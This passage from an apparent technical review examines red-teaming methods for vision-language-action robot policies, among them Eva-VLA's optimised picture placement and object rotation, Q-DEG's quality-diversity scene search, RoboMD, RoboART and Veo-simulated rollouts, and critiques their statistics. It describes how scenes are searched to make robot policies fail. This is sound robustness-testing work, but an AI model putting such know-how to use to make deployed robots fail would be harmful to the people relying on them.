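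This matters most for the picture, which has only two coordinates. With 500 rollouts, a tester could try a grid of about 22 by 22 positions, which would also show how many bad places there are and how far each one extends. CMA-ES moves a single cloud of samples towards one of them. For three angles, 500 rollouts allow only about eight values per angle. If each angle covers a full turn, these values are 45 degrees apart, and a narrow range of bad orientations could easily fall between them. An optimiser guided by the robot's actions is therefore easier to justify for orientation.

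An and colleagues did give their methods equal budgets, and their adaptive method did worse than spreading rollouts evenly. But they were trying to map all the dangerous areas, and a method that does this poorly may still be good at finding a single bad point.

### Spreading the search result out

The search ends with a distribution of bad settings, so it is natural to ask how exact those settings need to be. Liu, Ruan and colleagues spread the final distribution out tenfold and tested π0.5 again on the Spatial suite:

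| Change | Failure rate, as found | Failure rate, spread tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Picture placement | 75% | 17% |
| Object rotation | 98% | 18% |

Most of the harm disappears. The search had found settings much worse than the wider range of settings around them, as expected if failures are concentrated in particular places.

The policy still failed in 17% and 18% of the widened tests. Suppose "tenfold" means ten times the standard deviation in every direction, and the harmful region is a disc around the centre with a radius of two of the original standard deviations. The original cloud would put 86% of its pictures inside that disc, and the wider cloud only 2%. For three angles, the corresponding figures are 74% and 0.2%. With a background failure rate of a few per cent, the policy should then have failed in well under 10% of the widened tests. Because the actual rates were higher, the harmful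 region is probably larger than this disc, or there are other bad settings further out.

For pictures, the widened result is close to the 12% for random placement, although the random figure covers all four suites. For rotation, it is well below the 35% for random rotation. The Spatial suite may be less sensitive to random rotation than the others, or even the wider cloud may cover a milder range of orientations than uniform sampling does. A narrow failure region matters more in use if a robot often meets settings inside it, and this test does not measure how often that happens.

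### A picture is not a solid object

Physical objects can block the gripper, hide the target from the camera or get knocked over, and these effects cause part of the harm in most clutter experiments. A barcode on the table can't do any of these things, so the picture results are not a worst-case test of clutter. The most harmful placements for a mug could be quite different from those for a picture.

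The same limitation makes the result easier to interpret, because a flat picture can affect the policy only through the camera. In *Distracted Robot*, it was unclear how many failures came from a changed image and how many from an obstructed arm. Here, the task remains as feasible as before, as long as the target is visible and the instruction is clear. When moving a barcode raises π0.5's failure rate from 12% to 46%, the increase must come from how the policy responds to the image.

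The failures support this. When pictures were badly placed, the robot's movements oscillated and drifted consistently in one direction, and the robot sometimes lost contact with the object. Liu, Ruan and colleagues give these as examples and don't count how often they occurred. The oscillation suggests that the picture affects the policy repeatedly as the camera images change, and the steady drift suggests a bias that later images don't correct.

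An and colleagues tested solid distractors on LIBERO. Averaged over the whole table, the failure rate was 31% for π0.5, 33% for OpenVLA-OFT and 15% for UniVLA. The π0.5 figure is well above the 12% for a randomly placed picture. A solid object can block the robot as well as distract it visually, but the two experiments also differ in their tasks and in what they add to the scene, so the gap can't be attributed to solidity alone.

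### Which rotations are fair

The rotation results have the highest failure rates and are the hardest to interpret. Rotation changes an object that the task depends on, so it doesn't test whether the policy can ignore something irrelevant. A robot that fails to pick up an overturned cup may have detected the cup correctly but never learned to grasp it in that position. In the examples that Liu, Ruan and colleagues describe, the robot began with much the same movement as usual and then put the object down in the wrong place. They attribute this to errors in the policy's spatial understanding. The robot may instead have carried out its usual movement, which didn't suit the object's new orientation.

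Some orientations may also make the task impossible. A two-fingered gripper often lifts a bowl by the rim, with one finger inside and one outside. If the bowl is upside down, the rim is against the table and there may be nothing to grip. An object that starts at an odd angle can also topple or roll before the arm reaches it, which changes its position. LIBERO-Plus showed that many policies do much worse when the target's position changes, so some failures blamed on rotation may be failures to find the object.

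*Eva-VLA* keeps the picture visible and within the workspace, but it allows any object orientation, including any in which no robot could succeed. The failure bonus makes this gap more serious. An impossible orientation fails every time and so always earns the bonus, which means the search strongly favors it. Either a very effective search for weaknesses or a search that had drifted into impossible scenes could produce the 98% failure rate on the Spatial suite.

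Other searches guard against this. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, describe a search that also rewards finding different kinds of failure. It repairs scenes that no longer match the instruction and gives a score of zero to any scene in which all four rollouts fail. That rule would reject a scene with a true failure rate of 98% about 92% of the time. It would discard many real weaknesses along with the impossible scenes, so it suits a search for useful training scenes better than a measurement of the worst case. To measure the worst case, a tester could check each bad orientation by having a person steer the arm, or by using a planning program as Guru and colleagues did, and keep only the orientations in which the task can be done.

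### Training on the bad scenes

There is some indirect evidence that many of the bad orientations are feasible, because training on scenes from the search made π0.5 more robust:

| Test | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised pictures | 45.5% | 24.3% |
| Optimised rotations | 85.8% | 56.8% |
| Unaltered scenes | 4% | 5% |

After training, the policy succeeded in 43.2% of the rotation tests, so the task was possible in those scenes. In the other 56.8%, the task may have been impossible, or the policy may still not have learned to handle the scene.

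Training removed almost half of the picture failures but only about a third of the rotation failures. This gap is plausible even if every rotation is feasible, because a turned object may require a grasp that appears nowhere in the original demonstrations. A picture leaves the correct movement unchanged, so the policy only has to learn to ignore it.

The improvement for pictures is similar to what An and colleagues achieved with solid distractors. Training π0.5 once on demonstrations from its blind spots reduced its average failure rate over the table from 31% to 16%. The rate was 8% after a second round and 10% after a third. Repeating the search and training may therefore help *Eva-VLA* too, at least for the first few rounds.

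A retrained policy that rarely fails in the scenes the first search found may still fail in others. For example, it can learn to ignore a barcode in one corner but still fail when the barcode is in another. The stricter test is to repeat the whole search on the retrained policy and compare the highest failure rates from the two searches.

The small change on unaltered scenes is reassuring but doesn't show that training did no other harm. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) found in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* that simple training on varied lighting can teach a VLA to treat colour largely as noise. Such a policy could still do well on LIBERO if it has memorised where each object usually stands, and then fail when colour is the only way to tell two objects apart. Tests of a repaired policy should therefore include tasks that depend on whatever the training might have taught it to ignore.

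### The hardware test

Liu, Ruan and colleagues also tested the changes on a real arm, an AgileX Piper with a simple gripper and one fixed camera. The policy was OpenVLA, trained on real-world recordings from the BridgeData V2 dataset. They used three tasks (grasping, positioning and placing an object) and ran 50 trials for each of the three types of change. On average, 44.6% of the attacks succeeded, or about 67 of 150 trials. With so few trials, the margin of error is about eight percentage points in either direction.

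The average includes the lighting trials, so it doesn't measure the effect of pictures and rotations alone. It also needs a baseline, because OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of unaltered rollouts in LIBERO and could easily fail at least as often on a real arm with a new camera view. To show that the search matters on hardware, the same arm would have to run the same tasks in unaltered scenes and with random changes. The trials do show that failures can look similar on a real arm, which made the same kind of jerky, oscillating movements as the simulated one.

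## Q-DEG: searching object positions and colours for many different failures

*Eva-VLA* changes one aspect of a scene at a time, and its search converges on a single cluster of bad settings. But a policy may have many separate weak points, and some may appear only when several things change at once. Q-DEG (Quality Diversity for Diverse Environment Generation), a method from Zhao and colleagues, varies object positions, colours, lighting and the camera together to collect as many different failures as it can. The scenes are then used for training, so the search targets ones in which the policy often fails but sometimes succeeds.

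### Twenty-five numbers and a repair step

Each scene is defined by 25 numbers. Six set the camera's position and angle, three set the light's position, three set the table's background colour and three set the colour of reflections. The remaining ten are for the objects, enough for two coordinates for each of five. The tasks come from LIBERO's Spatial suite, where the robot has to put one of two identical bowls on a plate, so the target bowl and the plate change position as well as the distractors.

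Moving objects freely can produce a scene that doesn't match the instruction. For example, the robot may be told to pick up the bowl next to the plate when the search has moved that bowl to the far end of the table. Q-DEG repairs such a scene before running it. It solves a small optimisation problem to find the scene that satisfies the required spatial relations with the smallest sum of squared changes to the proposed parameters. In the example, the bowl and plate move towards each other just far enough to count as next to each other.

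Q-DEG also subtracts the size of the repair from the score it passes to the optimiser, which steers the search towards scenes that need little repair.

### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search looks for many good solutions that differ in some chosen respect, whereas an ordinary optimiser looks for one best solution. It divides the range of possible differences into cells and tries to fill each cell with the best solution of that kind. The filled grid is called an archive. *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with the Q-DEG paper, had already used this approach to find instructions that describe a task correctly but still make a VLA fail. Q-DEG keeps the instruction fixed and changes the scene.

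The result depends heavily on how the archive distinguishes scenes. Zhao and colleagues sort scenes by the policy's internal activations. Sorting by the 25 scene parameters would put two scenes that differed only in the position of the light in separate cells, even if the policy responded to both in the same way. The method records the last hidden layer before the action output at the start of each rollout, which gives 1,024 values for π0.5. Principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data, reduces these to two numbers that capture about half of the variation and determine the scene's place on a grid of 100 by 100 cells.

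Q-DEG therefore needs some access to the policy's internals but uses no gradients, so it falls between black-box and white-box search.

The aim is to maximise

> the sum, over all occupied cells, of the highest failure rate found in each cell

A second scene in the same cell adds nothing to this sum unless the policy fails on it more often than on the first. CMA-ES, the optimiser that *Eva-VLA* also uses, proposes scenes in batches of eight, and the policy attempts each scene four times. Four attempts allow only a few possible failure rates, so most new scenes would tie with the record in their cell or fall short of it, giving the optimiser little information to guide its search. Q-DEG therefore compares each scene with a threshold that starts at zero. Whenever a new scene's failure rate exceeds the threshold, the threshold moves a tenth of the way towards that rate.

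If every scene in one cell fails in three rollouts out of four, the first scores 0.75, the second 0.675 and the twelfth only 0.24. A scene in an untouched cell scores 0.25 with one failure in four rollouts, so by the twelfth scene the optimiser gains more by trying a new cell. If no scene in a batch beats its threshold, the search restarts from the hardest scene in a randomly chosen occupied cell.

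The activations come from the start of the rollout, so they reflect how the policy first responds to the scene but not how it later fails. Two scenes with different table colours could land in distant cells even if the gripper ends up at the same wrong spot in both. An archive with hundreds of entries may therefore contain far fewer distinct weaknesses.

### Why a scene that always fails scores zero

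A scene scores zero if all four rollouts fail. This removes impossible scenes and ensures that every scene with a positive score has at least one success. Zhao and colleagues need these successes because the policy will later train on them.

The rule also changes what the search looks for. Take a scene with a true failure rate of p. The observed failure rate averages p, but with probability p⁴ all four rollouts fail and a score of 1 becomes 0. Leaving aside thresholds and repairs:

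> expected score = p − p⁴

| True failure rate | 20% | 50% | 63% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0 |

Q-DEG favours scenes in which the policy fails somewhat more often than it succeeds, because the score peaks at a failure rate of 63%. A scene in which the policy fails 95% of the time scores lower than one in which it fails 20% of the time.

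A success also doesn't prove that the instruction is clear. If both bowls stood next to the plate and the policy picked one at random, it would fail about half the time, and the scoring rule would give this ambiguous scene close to the highest possible score. The repair step therefore has to make sure that the target fits the description and the spare bowl doesn't.

### What 3,200 rollouts found

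Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with two simpler methods on three policies: π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. Randomization draws scenes from a narrow Gaussian around the default scene, while the other method uses CMA-ES to search for failures without rewarding variety. All three methods repair their scenes, and each had 3,200 rollouts per policy, enough to test 800 scenes four times each. The main measure was the number of scenes with mixed results, meaning at least one failure and at least one success.

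Every method found hundreds of these scenes. Plain CMA-ES found about as many as Q-DEG overall, but its scenes clustered around a few configurations. Q-DEG did better on π0.5, the most robust of the three policies. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because varied scenes act as "stepping stones", where an unremarkable scene in a new cell can lead the search to a much harder one nearby.

Q-DEG also produced the most visually varied scenes, as measured by using an image-recognition network to compare the first camera image of each scene. Tilting the camera or recolouring the table can alone change that image, so varied scenes are only weak evidence of varied failures.

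An appendix reports a fourth method, which draws every parameter uniformly from its whole valid range. Out of 800 scenes, it found this many with mixed results, averaged over three runs:

- π0-FAST: 0
- OpenVLA-OFT: 29
- π0.5: 179

The counts are low because the policies failed consistently in these scenes. When the allowed set is this wide, random draws already find scenes in which π0-FAST always fails, so no optimiser is needed. The task may be impossible in some of these scenes, for instance if the camera no longer shows the bowl. Finding scenes that are both harmful and feasible is harder, and uniform sampling did badly at this for the two weaker policies.

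The comparison also shows that the average-case failure rate depends strongly on the distribution of test conditions. π0-FAST succeeds in 96.80% of rollouts on the default tasks but fails in almost all rollouts when the same 25 parameters vary over their full range.

### Training on the policy's own successes

Zhao and colleagues repair the policy through self-imitation, training it on recordings of its own successful rollouts. From each scene where some rollouts succeed and others fail, they keep only the shortest success, because different solutions to the same scene can give the policy conflicting examples. They add 10% of the original training data to limit forgetting and then train for 10,000 steps.

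Self-imitation doesn't need a person to operate the robot, whereas An and colleagues needed human operators to record successes in the blind spots. But it can only make a policy more reliable in scenes where the policy sometimes succeeds, because there are no successes to copy from scenes where it always fails.

Each method set aside a fifth of its mixed-result scenes for testing. The table shows success rates for π0.5 before training and after training on the scenes from each method:

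| Test scenes | Before training | Trained on random scenes | Trained on uniform scenes | Trained on CMA-ES scenes | Trained on Q-DEG scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default tasks | 98.40% | 85.60% | 94.00% | 93.60% | 95.60% |
| Random set | 77.38% | 77.98% | 76.79% | 83.33% | 88.09% |
| CMA-ES set | 54.98% | 49.39% | 60.19% | 69.17% | 58.00% |
| Q-DEG set | 38.03% | 61.82% | 71.67% | 70.45% | 81.81% |

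The first column shows that both searches found harder scenes than random sampling did, and that Q-DEG's were the hardest. The 77.38% for the random set is not an average-case success rate, because the set leaves out every scene with four successes or four failures. The set also includes some scenes that entered by chance, because the policy could have succeeded at most 75% of the time on them during the search but did better when it tried them again.

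Training on Q-DEG's scenes more than doubled success on the Q-DEG set, from 38.03% to 81.81%, and lowered success on the default tasks by less than three points. It raised success on the CMA-ES set by only three points, compared with 14 for training on CMA-ES scenes. Training on scenes from either search thus helped most on scenes from that same search.

The default tasks and the random set allow a fairer comparison of Q-DEG with plain CMA-ES. Q-DEG leads by two points on the default tasks and by five on the random set. The percentages for the random set are consistent with only 42 test scenes, in which case the five-point lead is eight rollouts out of 168. That is weak evidence that Q-DEG's training scenes are better for π0.5 than those from plain CMA-ES.

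The results for OpenVLA-OFT are more convincing. Training on Q-DEG's scenes raised its success rate on the CMA-ES set from 45.75% to 75.79%, while training on CMA-ES's own scenes raised it only to 48.27%. The policy probably learned too little from a few clusters of similar scenes to handle other scenes, even others from the same search.

For π0.5, the policy trained on uniformly sampled scenes beat the one trained on random scenes by eight to eleven points on three of the four tests and trailed by about one point on the other, though Zhao and colleagues call uniform sampling "only comparable" to randomization. The uniform-trained policy also did slightly better than the Q-DEG-trained one on the CMA-ES set. Some of Q-DEG's advantage over randomization may therefore come from using a wider range of scenes, which doesn't require a search if the policy is robust enough to succeed in some of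 them.

### When the searched scenes are easier than the random ones

Before any training, the three policies had these success rates:

| Policy | Default tasks | Random set | CMA-ES set | Q-DEG set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.80% | 29.15% | 27.90% | 54.83% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.20% | 56.25% | 45.75% | 47.19% |
| π0.5 | 98.40% | 77.38% | 54.98% | 38.03% |

For π0-FAST, the scenes from Q-DEG were much easier than the random ones. The scoring rule can produce this result even if the search works as intended.

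π0-FAST is fragile, and many scenes close to the default one probably make it fail nearly every time. A scene with a true failure rate of 90% has a 34% chance of yielding at least one success in four rollouts, so about a third of such scenes enter the random set and pull its success rate down. The same scene has an expected score of only 0.24 in Q-DEG, compared with 0.44 for a scene that fails half the time. The search therefore moves towards scenes that π0-FAST finds easier.

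With π0.5, most random scenes score poorly because they are too easy, so the same rule pushes the search towards harder ones. Scenes with a 37% success rate have the highest expected score, and π0.5 succeeded in 38.03% of rollouts on its Q-DEG set. The close match may be partly luck, but the difficulty of a Q-DEG set clearly depends on both the scoring rule and the policy.

Q-DEG's preference for new cells probably contributes too, since a scene with only one failure in four rollouts can score well if the archive has nothing similar. Excluding total failures is probably not the whole explanation, because the CMA-ES set also excludes them and π0-FAST still succeeded in only 27.90% of its rollouts there.

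These numbers can't be used to rank the policies. π0-FAST scores higher than π0.5 on the Q-DEG sets, but each policy was tested on scenes from its own search, and π0-FAST's search had discarded the scenes where it failed completely.

Training also helped π0-FAST less. With Q-DEG's scenes, its success rose from 29.15% to 48.73% on the random set but by less than two points on each of the other two sets. Its success on the default tasks fell from 96.80% to 89.60%, and training on random scenes reduced it to 68.60%. Zhao and colleagues describe the losses on the default tasks as slight, which is fair for Q-DEG on the two stronger policies but not for the 28-point drop π0-FAST had after training on random scenes.

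### A real arm that reached for empty table

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether this training carries over to a real Kinova JACO arm. The two tasks were to grasp the bowl at the centre of the table and to grasp the bowl next to the plate. The researchers built simulated copies of both tasks and trained π0.5 on 40 simulated demonstrations of each. Each method then had 832 simulated rollouts across 208 scenes to find training material. The comparison policy received the same amount of extra training on the original demonstrations.

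Each policy made 20 real attempts at each task. An attempt counted as a success if the gripper reached around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes, so the robot did not have to lift the bowl.

The policy trained on Q-DEG's scenes moved to the correct bowl more consistently than the other policies, whose grippers often ended up at the same few wrong locations. In the plotted results for the task with the plate, the comparison policy often went to an empty area above and to the right of the bowl, while the policy trained on CMA-ES scenes often stopped below and to the right of it. These are wrong-target failures under the definition used here, even though no other object was at those spots.

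Zhao and colleagues think the policies had overfitted to positions in their training scenes. This fits the finding of Fei and colleagues that many policies learn where the target usually is. If so, a varied set of scenes would help, because a policy can't rely on a memorised position when the bowl's position changes between scenes.

Twenty attempts give only a rough estimate of a policy's success rate. A policy with a true success rate of 50% would succeed 6 to 14 times in about 96% of such tests. The trials also used the two tasks themselves and did not recreate the harmful scenes from the simulator, so they test whether the training transfers to a real arm, but not whether a failure found by Q-DEG would happen there too.

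### Moving only the bystanders

Q-DEG varies all 25 parameters at once, so it does not isolate the effect of distractor position. The policy may fail because the camera has tilted, because the target bowl has moved, or because of a combination of changes that would be harmless individually. To find the cause in a harmful scene, one could reset one group of parameters at a time to its default values and rerun the policy. The search could also vary only the distractors, since Zhao and colleagues note that the method works with other choices of parameters.

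No published study appears to have used an optimiser that responds to a policy's failures and moves only bystander objects, though several come close.

*FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) also chooses scenes that look likely to fail and differ from those already tried. It predicts which scenes will fail with a small model, which it retrains after each rollout. The policy GR00T-N1.6 succeeded in 34.7% of scenes chosen this way, compared with 64.4% for a baseline. But each scene contains only the object that the robot has to pick up.

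Tang and colleagues optimise the positions of added objects using only the geometry of the arm. They sample 15,000 arm postures and place 5 cm boxes in the parts of the workspace that the arm occupies most often. With one box, π0.5 succeeded in 47.4% of trials, compared with 58.6% when the box was placed randomly. Conventional planning programs still succeeded in 62% to 83% of attempts with one optimised box, so the task usually remained possible. The 11-point gap is therefore more informative about the policy than the total failure with five boxes. Because the method never runs the policy during the search, it can find places where a box obstructs the arm but cannot search for places where a box misleads the policy.

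In *EnvTrap* (2026), Liu, Lei and colleagues rearrange only the objects already in a scene, using handwritten rules to make the normal action dangerous. For example, a robot told to clear a desk may remove an object that now supports a heavy one. Five policies caused the hazard in 83.4% of cases on average. The robots typically go to the right object, so they fail because they don't anticipate consequences, not because they are distracted. A distractor search could borrow the experiment's control, a second rearrangement that looks about equally unusual but removes the dangerous relation. For example, if moving a mug makes a robot fail, the control would move the same mug just as far in a harmless direction.

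A well-chosen guess can also reveal a severe failure without any search. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) puts a distractor where the target usually stands. Success for π0.5 fell from 97.2% to 22.25%, but stayed between 88.25% and 94.25% with distractors that shared the target's category, colour, shape or use. On a real Franka arm, π0.5 went from ten successes in ten attempts to one in ten on one task and none on another. The target has to move to make room for the distractor, so these results combine the effects of both changes. A search that moved only non-target objects could not find this arrangement, because the target would still occupy the spot.

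The closest match is the experiment by An and colleagues, who moved one distractor, changed nothing else, and covered the table evenly instead of using an optimiser. Their maps suggest that an optimiser could help, because neighbouring positions tend to carry similar risks, so a search can move from a slightly harmful position towards a worse one. They measured this similarity with Moran's I, which is near 0 when neighbouring cells are unrelated and near 1 when they are very similar. It was 0.86 for π0.5 and 0.49 for UniVLA on LIBERO.

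Testing an even grid of positions is practical with one distractor. But three different distractors on the same 49 cells can be arranged in about 118,000 ways, before excluding overlaps, and testing each arrangement 20 times would take more than two million rollouts.

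## RoboMD and RoboART: predicting failures without running every scene

Each search described so far needed at least one rollout for every scene it considered. On a real arm, the 3,200 rollouts that Zhao and colleagues gave each search method would take about 107 hours at two minutes per attempt. An accurate simulator avoids running these rollouts on a real arm, but building one for a new workspace can take months.

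A search could cover many more scenes if it predicted most outcomes and ran only the scenes that seemed most likely to fail. RoboMD learns from labelled rollouts which scenes resemble past failures. RoboART edits photographs of the real table and measures how unfamiliar the edited images are to the policy. A third approach uses a video model to generate the whole rollout.

### RoboMD's map of successes and failures

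*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) first runs the policy under changes expected to cause trouble, such as a red table or dim light, and labels each rollout a success or a failure. One encoder processes the camera image and another a short description of the change, such as "Change the can color to red". A small network combines their outputs into an embedding, a point in space defined by 512 numbers.

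Training arranges these points by outcome. The network learns to classify each rollout as a success or failure, and it also minimises a contrastive loss, which adds up a cost for each pair of rollouts:

> same outcome: cost = d
>
> different outcomes: cost = max(0, m − d)

Here d is the distance between the two points and m is a fixed margin. With a margin of 1, two failures that are 0.6 apart have a loss of 0.6, so training pulls them together. A failure and a success that are 0.3 apart have a loss of 0.7, so training pushes them apart until the distance reaches 1 and the loss is zero.

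This loss treats all failures alike, so it pulls a failure on a red table towards a failure under green light as strongly as towards another failure on a red table. On its own, it would gather all failures at one point and all successes at another. Any information about the cause of a failure has to come from the two encoders, which were already trained on other data.

### An agent that searches without running the robot

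RoboMD then trains a second policy, the search agent, to move through this space towards failures. It uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. At each step the agent proposes a point. Most points have no rollout of their own, so the method finds the nearest labelled rollout and uses its outcome to calculate the reward:

> nearest rollout failed: reward = A / (1 + penalty) − 5 × repeats
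>
> nearest rollout succeeded: reward = −B / (horizon × (1 + penalty))

A and B are positive constants, the penalty grows with the distance from the labelled rollouts, and "repeats" counts how many times in a row the agent has chosen the same point. The horizon is presumably the number of steps allowed in one search. If A is 100, a point exactly on a known failure gets a reward of 100, and a point with a penalty of 1 gets 50. Two repeats reduce the reward by 10, which encourages the agent to try other points. After training, the agent gives higher probability to changes it predicts will cause failure, so its probabilities can rank possible scenes.

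These steps need few resources because they never involve the robot, but they provide no new information about it. After a million steps, the agent still has only the labelled outcomes to learn from, so it is unclear how much it adds to the map. The benchmark doesn't compare the agent with the network's own success-or-failure classifier or with simply looking up the nearest labelled rollout, which would be the natural comparisons.

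The case for RoboMD rests on its experiments, because neither of its proofs covers the method as used. Sagar and colleagues prove that guidance from the map leaves the best search strategy unchanged, but the proof assumes a function that assigns a single number to each state, and they use the 512-number embedding instead. Their second proof, about efficient exploration, assumes a bonus for uncertainty that the reward above doesn't include.

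### How well RoboMD ranks scenes

The main test used 500 pairs of scenes. In each pair, the policy had succeeded in one scene and failed in the other. Each method had to pick the failure, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Lift | Square | Pick and place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMD with PPO | 82.3% | 84.0% | 76.0% | 80.7% |
| RoboMD with A2C | 74.2% | 79.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
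| RoboMD with SAC | 51.2% | 54.6% | 50.8% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 57.4% | 48.6% | 57.0% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.0% | 36.4% | 37.4% | 44.3% |

A2C and SAC are alternative reinforcement-learning algorithms. SAC did barely better than guessing, so the method needs both a good map and an agent that learns from it.

The vision-language models were at a disadvantage because they received at most five examples, while RoboMD had trained on many rollouts of the policy being evaluated. They also date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models could do.

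Predicting the effect of new variations is harder. On 21 variations absent from its training, RoboMD's accuracy was 61%, 68%, 74% or 80%, depending on the task and policy. If these are shares of 21 yes-or-no predictions, 61% is about 13 correct answers, and coin flips would do at least that well 19% of the time. The 80% is much stronger evidence, since coin flips would match it less than 1% of the time. But coin flips may be too weak a baseline, because if 14 of the 21 variations cause failure, a method that always predicts failure scores 67%.

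On a real UR5e arm, RoboMD correctly ranked four objects, including a piece of bread absent from its training, by how likely the policy was to fail with them. A random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of being correct.

The simulated tests changed colours, sizes and lighting. On the Lift task, for example, the 21 changes were four cube colours, four table colours, four robot colours, three cube sizes, two table sizes and four lighting conditions. None of the tests added or moved a distractor, so these results apply to surface appearance rather than clutter.

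### Choosing what to train on

Sagar and colleagues also used RoboMD's ranking to choose training data for a policy that lifts a cube:

| Failures used for fine-tuning | Accuracy | Data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.91% | – |
| RoboMD's selection | 92.83% | 1.29 GB |
| Three types of failure | 75.41% | 1.29 GB |
| Five types | 81.25% | 2.15 GB |
| Six types | 64.76% | 2.58 GB |
| All failures | 85.48% | 9.00 GB |

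RoboMD's selection scored seven points higher than the full set while using a seventh of the data. The paper's text gives 85.48% as the result for randomly selected failures, but its tables list it under all failures. The file sizes support the tables, because 9 GB at 0.43 GB per type is about 21 types.

The fairest comparison is with the other 1.29 GB set, which RoboMD's selection beat by 17 points. But there are 1,330 ways to choose three types from 21, and the tables give only one result for such a set. The drop from 81.25% to 64.76% when a sixth type was added also suggests that results vary a lot between training runs. Repeating each run would show how much of RoboMD's lead comes from its choice of data.

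### Why a predicted failure still has to be run

Sagar and colleagues call the points that RoboMD's agent visits "hypothesized" variations and note that some may be physically impossible. Predictions about real scenes are also hypotheses, because only a rollout can show whether the policy fails there.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate scenes cause failure, and a predictor flags 80% of these and 20% of the harmless scenes. It will flag 230 scenes, of which only 40, or 17%, are real failures. Running only the flagged scenes avoids more than three quarters of the rollouts, but it leaves ten real failures untested, and these may include the worst scene.

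### RoboART: editing the photograph

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, need no labelled failures. Their method, RoboART, predicts how a change will affect a policy from photographs taken at the start of ordinary attempts:

1. An image editor adds an object or changes a surface, following a written instruction. It makes four versions of each photograph, and a vision-language model picks the best one or rejects them all.
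2. The policy processes the edited image. RoboART records an internal embedding and measures its average distance from the most similar training images.
3. If this distance exceeds a threshold, the image counts as an anomaly.

The threshold depends on how well the policy normally does. If it succeeds in 65% of ordinary attempts, the threshold is set so that about 35% of ordinary images count as anomalies. Then:

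> predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited images that count as anomalies

If 60 of 100 images with a blue table exceed the threshold, the predicted success rate is 40%. This prediction doesn't identify which attempts will fail, because the 35% of ordinary images that are anomalous aren't necessarily the ones in which the policy failed. It also relies on the assumption that failures become more common at the same rate as anomalies, which Majumdar and colleagues test but do not derive.

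### RoboART's predictions against a real arm

The test used two policies that grasp objects on a pink mat. Both succeeded in about 65% of ordinary attempts. The hybrid policy switches between a planned path and direct control, while the other always outputs a short sequence of joint movements. Majumdar and colleagues predicted the effects of twelve changes: three colours of light, three table colours, four added objects (two bins, a laptop and a candle), a person near the table and a different table height. They then ran each policy at least 20 times under each change, more than 500 trials in total.

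| Policy | Rank correlation | Average error in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.8 | 10 points |
| Direct control only | 0.7 | 19 points |

RoboART correctly predicted that the hybrid policy would perform well with added objects and a person, lose some performance with new lighting or table colours, and do very badly at a different table height. The policy's real success rate at that height was about 10%.

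If the true success rate is 50%, a measurement from 20 trials will be off by about nine points on average. The 10-point error is close to this, but the 19-point error is about twice as large, so Majumdar and colleagues are too generous in describing it as roughly within the noise of 20 trials.

The results also depend on how many training images the method uses and how many neighbours it averages over. Other settings gave rank correlations from 0.49 to 0.79 for the hybrid policy and from 0.17 to 0.75 for the other policy. The main results use different settings for each policy, both close to the best of those tried. Someone with no hardware results would have to choose the settings without knowing which ones predict best.

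To test the anomaly detector separately, Majumdar and colleagues gave it about 20 real images from each changed scene instead of the edited ones. The average error for the hybrid policy rose to 20 points. They note that fewer images make the estimates noisier, but some errors in the edited images may also have canceled errors in the detector by chance. For the second policy, the usual threshold classed most of the real images as anomalies, so they recalculated the threshold as if the policy's normal success rate were 80%. The resulting error of 21 points therefore doesn't measure a pure prediction.

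The edited scenes also differed from the real ones. The editor was instructed to add objects without covering anything on the mat, whereas the real distractors partly hid other objects. It also edited each camera's image separately, so an added object's appearance could be inconsistent between the overhead and wrist views.

### Training where RoboART predicted trouble

Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 demonstrations under each of the three changes that RoboART ranked as worst for the hybrid policy: blue light, a blue table and the new table height. After further training, the policy's success rate was two to seven times higher under these changes. It was also two to five times higher under the other lighting and table colours, for which they had added no data, and it improved in ordinary scenes.

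Training on a few difficult conditions can thus help with related ones. The experiment doesn't show how much the predictions contributed, because no policy received the same number of demonstrations from other conditions, such as red light and a red table, which might have worked just as well.

### A video model that generates the rollout

RoboART uses only the first image, so it cannot show what the robot would do next. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) generates the rest of the attempt with Veo 2, a video model trained further on robot recordings. The policy chooses a second of movement, and Veo generates the images the robot's four cameras would record if the arm moved that way. The policy then uses those images to choose its next movement, and the loop continues for eight seconds. People watch the video and judge whether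 the robot succeeded.

An image editor creates each new scene by changing the overhead view, and another version of Veo fills in the other three camera views. The researchers tested four changes: a small soft toy of about 8 to 10 cm, a large one of 25 to 30 cm, a coloured cloth on the table, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They then recreated the scenes with real objects. The whole project used more than 1,600 real trials.

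For the strongest policy, Veo predicted that both sizes of distractor would lower the success rate least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar target most. The real trials largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. If each change supplied one data point, that correlation rests on only four points, and four pairs of unrelated numbers would give one at least that high by chance about 7% of the time. The predicted success rates were also lower than the real ones.

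RoboART's hybrid policy likewise performed better with added objects than with a new table colour. Both results come from Google DeepMind and describe the average effect of a few chosen changes. Neither project searched for the most harmful place to put a toy, so some positions could still be harmful even though distractors had a small effect on average.

The videos can also show how a policy fails. Told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot moved towards a banana instead. Choromanski and colleagues say that a significant share of the failures with unfamiliar targets were like this, with the robot preferring a familiar object. An anomaly score could have flagged the scene but couldn't have shown that the robot would move towards the banana.

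They also used Veo to look for dangerous behaviour, then tested examples on hardware to see whether the predicted failures occurred. In one example, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it, both in the generated video and with real props.

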